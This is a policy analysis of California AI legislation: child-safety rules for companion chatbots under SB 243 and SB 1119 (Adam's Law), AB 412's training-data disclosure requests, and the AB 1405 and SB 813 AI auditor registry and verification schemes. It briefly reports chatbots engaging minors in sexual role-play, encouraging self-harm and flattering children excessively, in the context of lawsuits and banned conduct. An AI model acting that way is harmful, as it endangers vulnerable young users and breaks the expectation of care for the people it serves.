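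Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is AI. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

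When operators know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. AB 1064 would have covered written sexual role-play like that in the Setzer case, but this wording may not.

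### Two ballot measures become one

Common Sense Media responded to the veto by proposing a ballot initiative with provisions similar to AB 1064's. In December 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed a rival initiative that mostly repeated SB 243. Under both proposals, the one with more votes would have prevailed.

On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. CalMatters (2026) reported that the act would have required age estimation, independent audits and limits on advertising to children, and would have barred chatbots from simulating romance with them. Common Sense Media gave up its proposed ban on minors' use of chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also gave up families' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the Attorney General, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

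The deal angered groups that had worked with Bauer-Kahan. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI alone. His group and another warned legislators that the measure covered only "severe harms" and left out emotional distress. Bennett added that amending it would take a two-thirds vote of the Legislature, a serious drawback in a fast-changing field. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold, and it never reached the ballot.

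### AB 2023 and SB 1119

The Legislature put much of the measure's framework into two parallel bills. Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, a Democratic Assembly member from Oakland, wrote AB 2023, and Padilla carried SB 1119 in the Senate with both as coauthors. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) shows that the Assembly passed AB 2023 by 66–8 on 26 May and that Senate Appropriations released it from the suspense file on 13 August. The three needed only one bill, however, and on 30 August Padilla had AB 2023 moved to the inactive file, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026). It died there. The Senate gave SB 1119 final approval the next day, 39–0.

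Late amendments to SB 1119 on 28 August narrowed families' ability to sue, which made the bill easier for companies to accept. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of the bill the same day. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, citing Politico, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sought to speak with Newsom in the last week of August. Nobody has shown that Altman caused the amendments, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week.

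Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) quoted Bauer-Kahan on the youth mental health crisis: "There isn't one of us that hasn't seen it first hand."

### What Adam's Law requires

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most duties start on 1 July. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers some general-purpose assistants. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

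**Age checks.** From January, operators must determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that apps will mostly rely on the user's phone or computer to signal their age bracket. When there is no signal, as is often the case in a web browser, operators must meet the standard of the state's 2024 social media law. The Attorney General's proposed rules under that law allow facial age estimation and government identification, but not simply asking users how old they are. An operator that excludes children has few other duties.

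**Risk assessment.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must evaluate the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, as well as privacy intrusions and illegal discrimination. It must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. If it uses only public benchmarks in the evaluation, it must justify that choice. It must also publish a child safety policy, but it need not publish the assessment.

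Operators must refer children at risk of self-harm to crisis services. If an operator determines that a threat is credible and imminent, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a helpline. Lecher reported that operators would have to alert parents, but the text at this stage allows them to offer the helpline instead. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the records for at least three years.

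**Default limits and parental controls.** By default, a child gets one hour per session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations are off. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and parents can block access entirely for children under 16. OpenAI had argued that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and support learning. The final text lets operators turn memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they add effective guardrails.

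Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing 14 things when talking to a child. These include encouraging self-harm, attempting to diagnose or treat an illness, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks and flattering the child excessively.

Operators may not sell the personal information they collect from children through a chatbot, or use it to target advertising in the children's chats. They may show labeled advertisements based on the current session.

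Independent auditors must check compliance by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's release if that is later, and every two years afterwards. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The Attorney General receives a summary and can obtain the confidential full report for cause. AB 1405 also became law, so the auditors will be subject to its registry.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents on their behalf, can sue over failures in crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or conduct, but this right does not cover a missing audit or the sale of data. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

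SB 1119 does not delay its repeal of SB 243's rules for known minors, so those rules end on 1 January 2027, six months before the new conduct rules and time limits begin. During those months the general suicide protocol will still apply, but the break reminders and the rule on sexual material will not.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 243 (2025) | SB 1119 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Operators offering companion chatbots to under-18s | Operators of companion chatbots; extra duties for known minors, until 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots; most duties apply only if they admit under-18s |
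| What is forbidden | Offering a child a chatbot foreseeably capable of six kinds of harm | Running a chatbot without a suicide protocol | Selling children's data, targeting ads with it, and manipulative design of safety controls |
| What operators must do | Determine users' ages from 2027 or treat them as children | Refer users to crisis services, disclose AI, report yearly | Check ages, assess risks, limit use, offer parental controls, prevent harmful conduct, undergo audits |
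| Who can sue | Attorney General; harmed children or their parents | Anyone injured by a violation | Public prosecutors; harmed children or their parents, for some violations |

SB 1119 kept a right for children to sue and most of AB 1064's list of harms. The main change was to the legal test, which now depends on whether a chatbot's operator took reasonable measures to prevent harm, rather than whether the chatbot could foreseeably cause it. This answers Newsom's objection, since a company can comply without proving that its model will never fail. But families suing over what a chatbot did will have to argue about the company's precautions. The law also no longer mentions punitive damages, which the June draft had allowed.

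### Objections to the new law

American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that a ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers was too vague and might violate the First Amendment. Committee staff replied that a machine has no free speech rights, and that its output may be too far removed from human expression to count as protected speech. They noted that a Florida judge had rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defense in the Setzer case, which later settled. That ruling is weak support because no higher court has decided the question, and staff acknowledged that restricting AI speech might still violate people's rights. The final text replaced "excessively sycophantic" with praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is plainer but not much more precise.

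CalChamber rightly objected that the June draft banned every use of children's data that the bill did not expressly authorize, but authorized none. The final law allows uses needed to provide a requested service, protect safety or comply with the law. TechNet, another industry group, objected that the time limits would restrict a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. A parent can raise the limits, but a teenager without a linked parent account cannot avoid them.

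Age checks also affect adults, who may have to scan their face or show identification to use a chatbot in a browser. The device signal is less intrusive because it reveals only an age bracket, and the Attorney General's proposed rules also allow cryptographic checks that reveal nothing else about the user. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted the protections to cover all users. An operator can skip the checks by applying the protections to everyone, but adults would then also face the two-hour limit until the operator actually knew they were not children.

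## What would her bills on training data and AI auditors let outsiders check?

AI companies rarely let outsiders see what they trained a model on, or check whether they follow their own safety rules. Bauer-Kahan wrote a bill on each problem. AB 412 would have let copyright owners ask a company whether it had trained a model on their work, but it died in August 2026. AB 1405, which Newsom signed the next month, regulates the auditors who check AI companies' compliance with state law, but does not require any company to hire one.

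### What AB 412 would have required

California already has a law on training data, AB 2013, which Jacqui Irwin wrote in 2024. It requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material. A novelist can learn from the summary that a developer used copyrighted material, but not whether it included her books.

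Bauer-Kahan meant AB 412 to answer that second question. The last version, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), would have required developers to put a request form on their websites. Copyright owners would have had to prove their identity, sign the request and give their works' registration numbers. The bill covered only works on file with the US Copyright Office and sound recordings made before 15 February 1972, which a separate federal law protects.

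The developer would then have had 30 days to search its training datasets and other records, and to send the owner a list of any of her works it found. The search had to be able to recognize works even if they had been cropped, excerpted or converted to another format. An owner could ask about many works in one request, but could normally make only one request per quarter for each model.

Each day past the deadline counted as a separate violation, worth $1,000 or the owner's actual damages, whichever was greater. The owner had to give the developer 30 days' notice before suing, and a developer that fixed the problem in that time owed nothing.

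The bill exempted models trained only on free public datasets, which copyright owners can search for themselves. It also exempted models trained only on works the developer owned or had licensed for training, models that universities or governments used only for noncommercial research, and models used only to operate aircraft.

Earlier versions, which CalMatters' *AB 412* (2026) collects, were much more demanding:

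| | February 2025 | May 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the developer must keep | All copyrighted works used, and their owners | Works it knows it used, others it can reasonably identify, and their owners; requests received | Requests received |
| Deadline for listing an owner's works | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Time to fix a violation before a lawsuit | None | None | 30 days |

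Bauer-Kahan gave up the catalog of works in June 2026, when she accepted amendments from the Senate's privacy committee. This made the bill far easier to comply with. But the search covered only the datasets and records that a developer still had, and the bill did not require it to keep them. A developer that had deleted its training data could have truthfully replied that it had found nothing.

### A voice actor's request

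Suppose a voice actor owns the registered copyrights in her recordings of 20 stories. She suspects a company used the recordings to train a speech generator, so she sends it her 20 registration numbers.

The company can't use a registration number to search audio files. The bill let the company ask for whatever else it reasonably needed, except a copy good enough to train on. It would probably have asked for a fingerprint, a code computed from a recording's distinctive features. A company can compare fingerprints to find matching files, but can't turn a fingerprint back into the recording.

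If the company had found 12 of the stories, it would have had to list them within 30 days. If it had ignored her, she could have sent a notice on day 31 and sued on day 61 for about $30,000. But the company could have answered during the notice period without penalty, so its real deadline was closer to 60 days.

The list would not have told her where the company got the recordings or how it had used them. Many voice actors could not have made a request at all, because clients often own the recordings they commission. Several actors who came to support the bill mentioned work for banks and car brands, and they may well not own those recordings. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, told senators that actors needed to know where their recordings were because their voices are biometric data. That is a good argument for giving rights to the person speaking, but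 AB 412 gave them to the copyright owner.

### Could companies have complied?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that compliance was practically impossible and that the bill would favor the largest firms, which could best afford to try. The argument about compliance was strong against earlier versions, because nobody has a complete list of who owns the works in a dataset scraped from the web. It is weaker against the June 2026 text, under which owners supplied their own registration numbers. EFF's lobbyist said on 8 June that the group was still reviewing the latest amendments, and two weeks later EFF was still listed as an opponent.

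CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), the transcript of that hearing, records the main technical argument, made by Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. Zhao makes Glaze and Nightshade, free tools that help visual artists protect their work from AI. He testified that software for finding duplicate or very similar files dates from 1993 and that storage companies such as Dell sell it today. He brought senators a handout with a working implementation.

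Adam Eisgrau of the Chamber of Progress replied that a fingerprint has to be unique to a work and still match it after changes. These aims conflict, so any system will miss some copies and wrongly flag others. He added that no single method works for text, images, audio, video and code.

Eisgrau was right that mistakes are unavoidable, but the bill required only a good-faith search "reasonably calculated" to produce accurate results, and it let developers use different methods for different media. Zhao's examples were easier than the task in the bill, since finding duplicate files on a hard drive is simpler than finding 30 seconds of a story in an enormous audio collection. Bauer-Kahan described a live demonstration in which a nonprofit searched public datasets for pictures of legislators and got answers instantly. That is encouraging for images, but it does not show whether the same would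 work for sound or for companies' private data.

The other opposition witness, Chudi Iregbulem, runs Beatmatch, a three-person company whose app connects people with similar tastes in music. He said he would have to document every song his users had ever played and find its owner. The amendments Bauer-Kahan accepted that day removed this duty. The bill probably did not cover his app anyway, because by his own account it recommends music rather than generating it. A small developer would still have found it harder than a large one to pay for a search system, although it would probably have had less data to search.

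### Fair use and federal law

Opponents also argued that the information would have little value, because training an AI model on copyrighted work is often fair use, which needs no permission. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) found only three trial court rulings directly on this point.

In a case against Anthropic, a judge ruled that training on books was fair use but downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. A second judge ruled for Meta, but only because the authors suing it had presented no meaningful evidence that its model hurt the market for their books. He expected authors with better evidence to win many such cases. In a third case, the legal research company Ross lost after using summaries from its rival Westlaw. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that an appeals court also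 ruled against Ross in September 2026 but distinguished its search tool from generative AI.

With the law this unsettled, a list of works could have been valuable. It could also have helped with claims about what a model produces. Copyright law allows two people to create similar works independently, so an artist has to show that the other side copied her work or at least had access to it. A famous artist can point to how widely her work has circulated, but an obscure one may have no evidence unless she sues and forces the company to disclose its data. Bauer-Kahan said Taylor Swift could afford to do that but the artists in the hearing room could not.

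Industry groups called this a state-run system of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. That is a fair description but a weak objection. Some owners would have learned that a company had not used their work, and Christopher Cabaldon, the committee's chair, thought this would prevent lawsuits.

Federal law might have preempted AB 412. The Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to the ones it grants, such as the right to copy a work. Judiciary Committee staff thought the bill created no such right, because it didn't restrict training or require payment for it. That seems right, since a right to be told about a use is different from a right to prevent it.

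Courts can also strike down a state law that obstructs the purposes of a federal one. Opponents pointed out that the Copyright Act already lets owners subpoena some information before suing, and argued that Congress had left no room for a state version. Staff said the outcome of such a challenge was unknown, because the federal appeals court that covers California had not set a clear test.

### How AB 412 died

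The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45–16 on 12 May 2025, but it became a two-year bill because of doubts about its feasibility. On 8 December, Bauer-Kahan's committee and the Senate Judiciary Committee held a joint hearing on AI and copyright at Stanford Law School. In CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025), she rejected the idea that California had to choose between its artists and its AI industry. Irwin said that AB 2013 had originally dealt with copyright, which proved "so incredibly complex", and that she wanted to see how the courts decided the pending cases. Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, counted 65 lawsuits against generative AI companies and thought the federal courts were handling them well.

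The Senate's privacy committee approved the narrower bill 6–2 on 8 June 2026. Thomas Umberg, who chairs the Judiciary Committee and had proposed the Stanford hearing, did not vote because he had not yet met everyone involved. His committee passed the bill later that month.

Senate Appropriations then held it on 13 August. Cost doesn't easily explain this, because the bill's official text was marked as not needing fiscal committee review. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Concept Art Association and more than 23,000 individuals had supported the bill. Opposition came from the technology industry, but also from groups such as Creative Commons and Public Knowledge, which favor wider public access to creative work.

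### AB 1405 and the auditors

Bauer-Kahan's 2025 bill to regulate AI auditors, AB 1405, also stalled. The Assembly passed it in June, but Senate Appropriations held it on 29 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The state agency that would run the program had estimated that it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

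She revived it in June 2026 alongside SB 813, a bill by Senator McNerney. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains why her staff thought both bills were necessary. Several bills had proposed compulsory AI audits, but by July 2026 none had become law with the audits intact. Staff attributed this to the lack of rules about who could be an auditor and what standards applied. They quoted a letter from CalChamber and three technology groups that called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". The lack of rules was only part of the reason, since CalChamber had also opposed compulsory outside audits in AB 1018 and SB 53.

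CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted text, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. A covered AI audit is an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems that is needed to comply with state law. An outside lab that tests a model's abilities for purely scientific reasons would presumably not have to register.

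To register, auditors must list the California laws they audit under, their certifications and the standards they follow, but they do not have to pass an exam or meet a minimum qualification. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The law is stricter about how auditors behave:

- They may not audit their own work, or any company in which they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to affect their judgment. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such an interest.
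- They may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on the matter under audit.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the company while it is under way.

An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job at the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them take one the day after they finish, which weakens their incentive to be tough. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

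Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditing firms may not punish employees who do. The agency may then investigate and can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. Complaints about accountants go to the state accountancy board. The law sets no fines of its own and does not require the agency to publish the complaints.

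Auditors must give the company a signed report that covers its deficiencies, the limits of the audit and whether it followed its own safety protocols. AB 1405 does not require anyone to show this report to the public or the state, so outsiders will learn who the auditors are but may not learn what they found.

### SB 813 and voluntary verification

SB 813 creates a higher status, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors that the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods to measure them.

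Under McNerney's original plan, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defense if someone sued them for an injury. By July 2026 he had replaced this with a seven-member state commission that would write two levels of safety standards. CalChamber objected that seven people could not have the expertise to write standards for every industry that uses AI.

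The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs and lose that status. The agency must consider their expertise and independence, and it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The text creates no commission and does not require the state to write safety standards for AI systems. An IVO may charge market rates, but its pay may not depend on the result. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding, but it does not have to disclose what it found.

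### Is any audit of a frontier model compulsory?

Neither law requires an audit of a frontier model. SB 813 states that it does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. AB 1405 regulates audits done for other reasons, such as the child safety audits in SB 1119. The first of those audits are due the day AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors begins, so AB 1405 would not stop a company that finished early from using one.

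SB 813 gives frontier developers one modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, but the audit does not decide the case. McNerney's first version offered a much stronger legal defense. The weaker version is probably better, because a company should not get immunity by paying for its own certificate.

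Other legislators have gone further. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits of the largest frontier developers. A bipartisan draft in Congress would require such developers to bring in a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year.

The leading AI companies were not the main obstacle by then. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. On the day Newsom signed the two California bills, OpenAI endorsed both and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Anthropic also publicly called for more than the California laws required. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that testing of powerful models by qualified outsiders should be mandatory and that the government should be able to block unsafe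 models.

The main objection came from companies that sell business software. Their trade association, the Business Software Alliance, said in *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California* that the two bills "put the cart before the horse" by setting up a California system while national and international standards were still developing. The alliance listed OpenAI as a member in a 2025 letter against AB 1405, so the alliance does not speak for all its members on this.

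The complaint about a separate California system is much weaker since McNerney dropped the commission, because SB 813 now requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. The alliance's objection about timing is stronger. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and few may still exist for many AI systems in 2029. But the registry's late start leaves more than two years to develop them, and auditors have little reason to invest in a field where almost nobody has to hire them.
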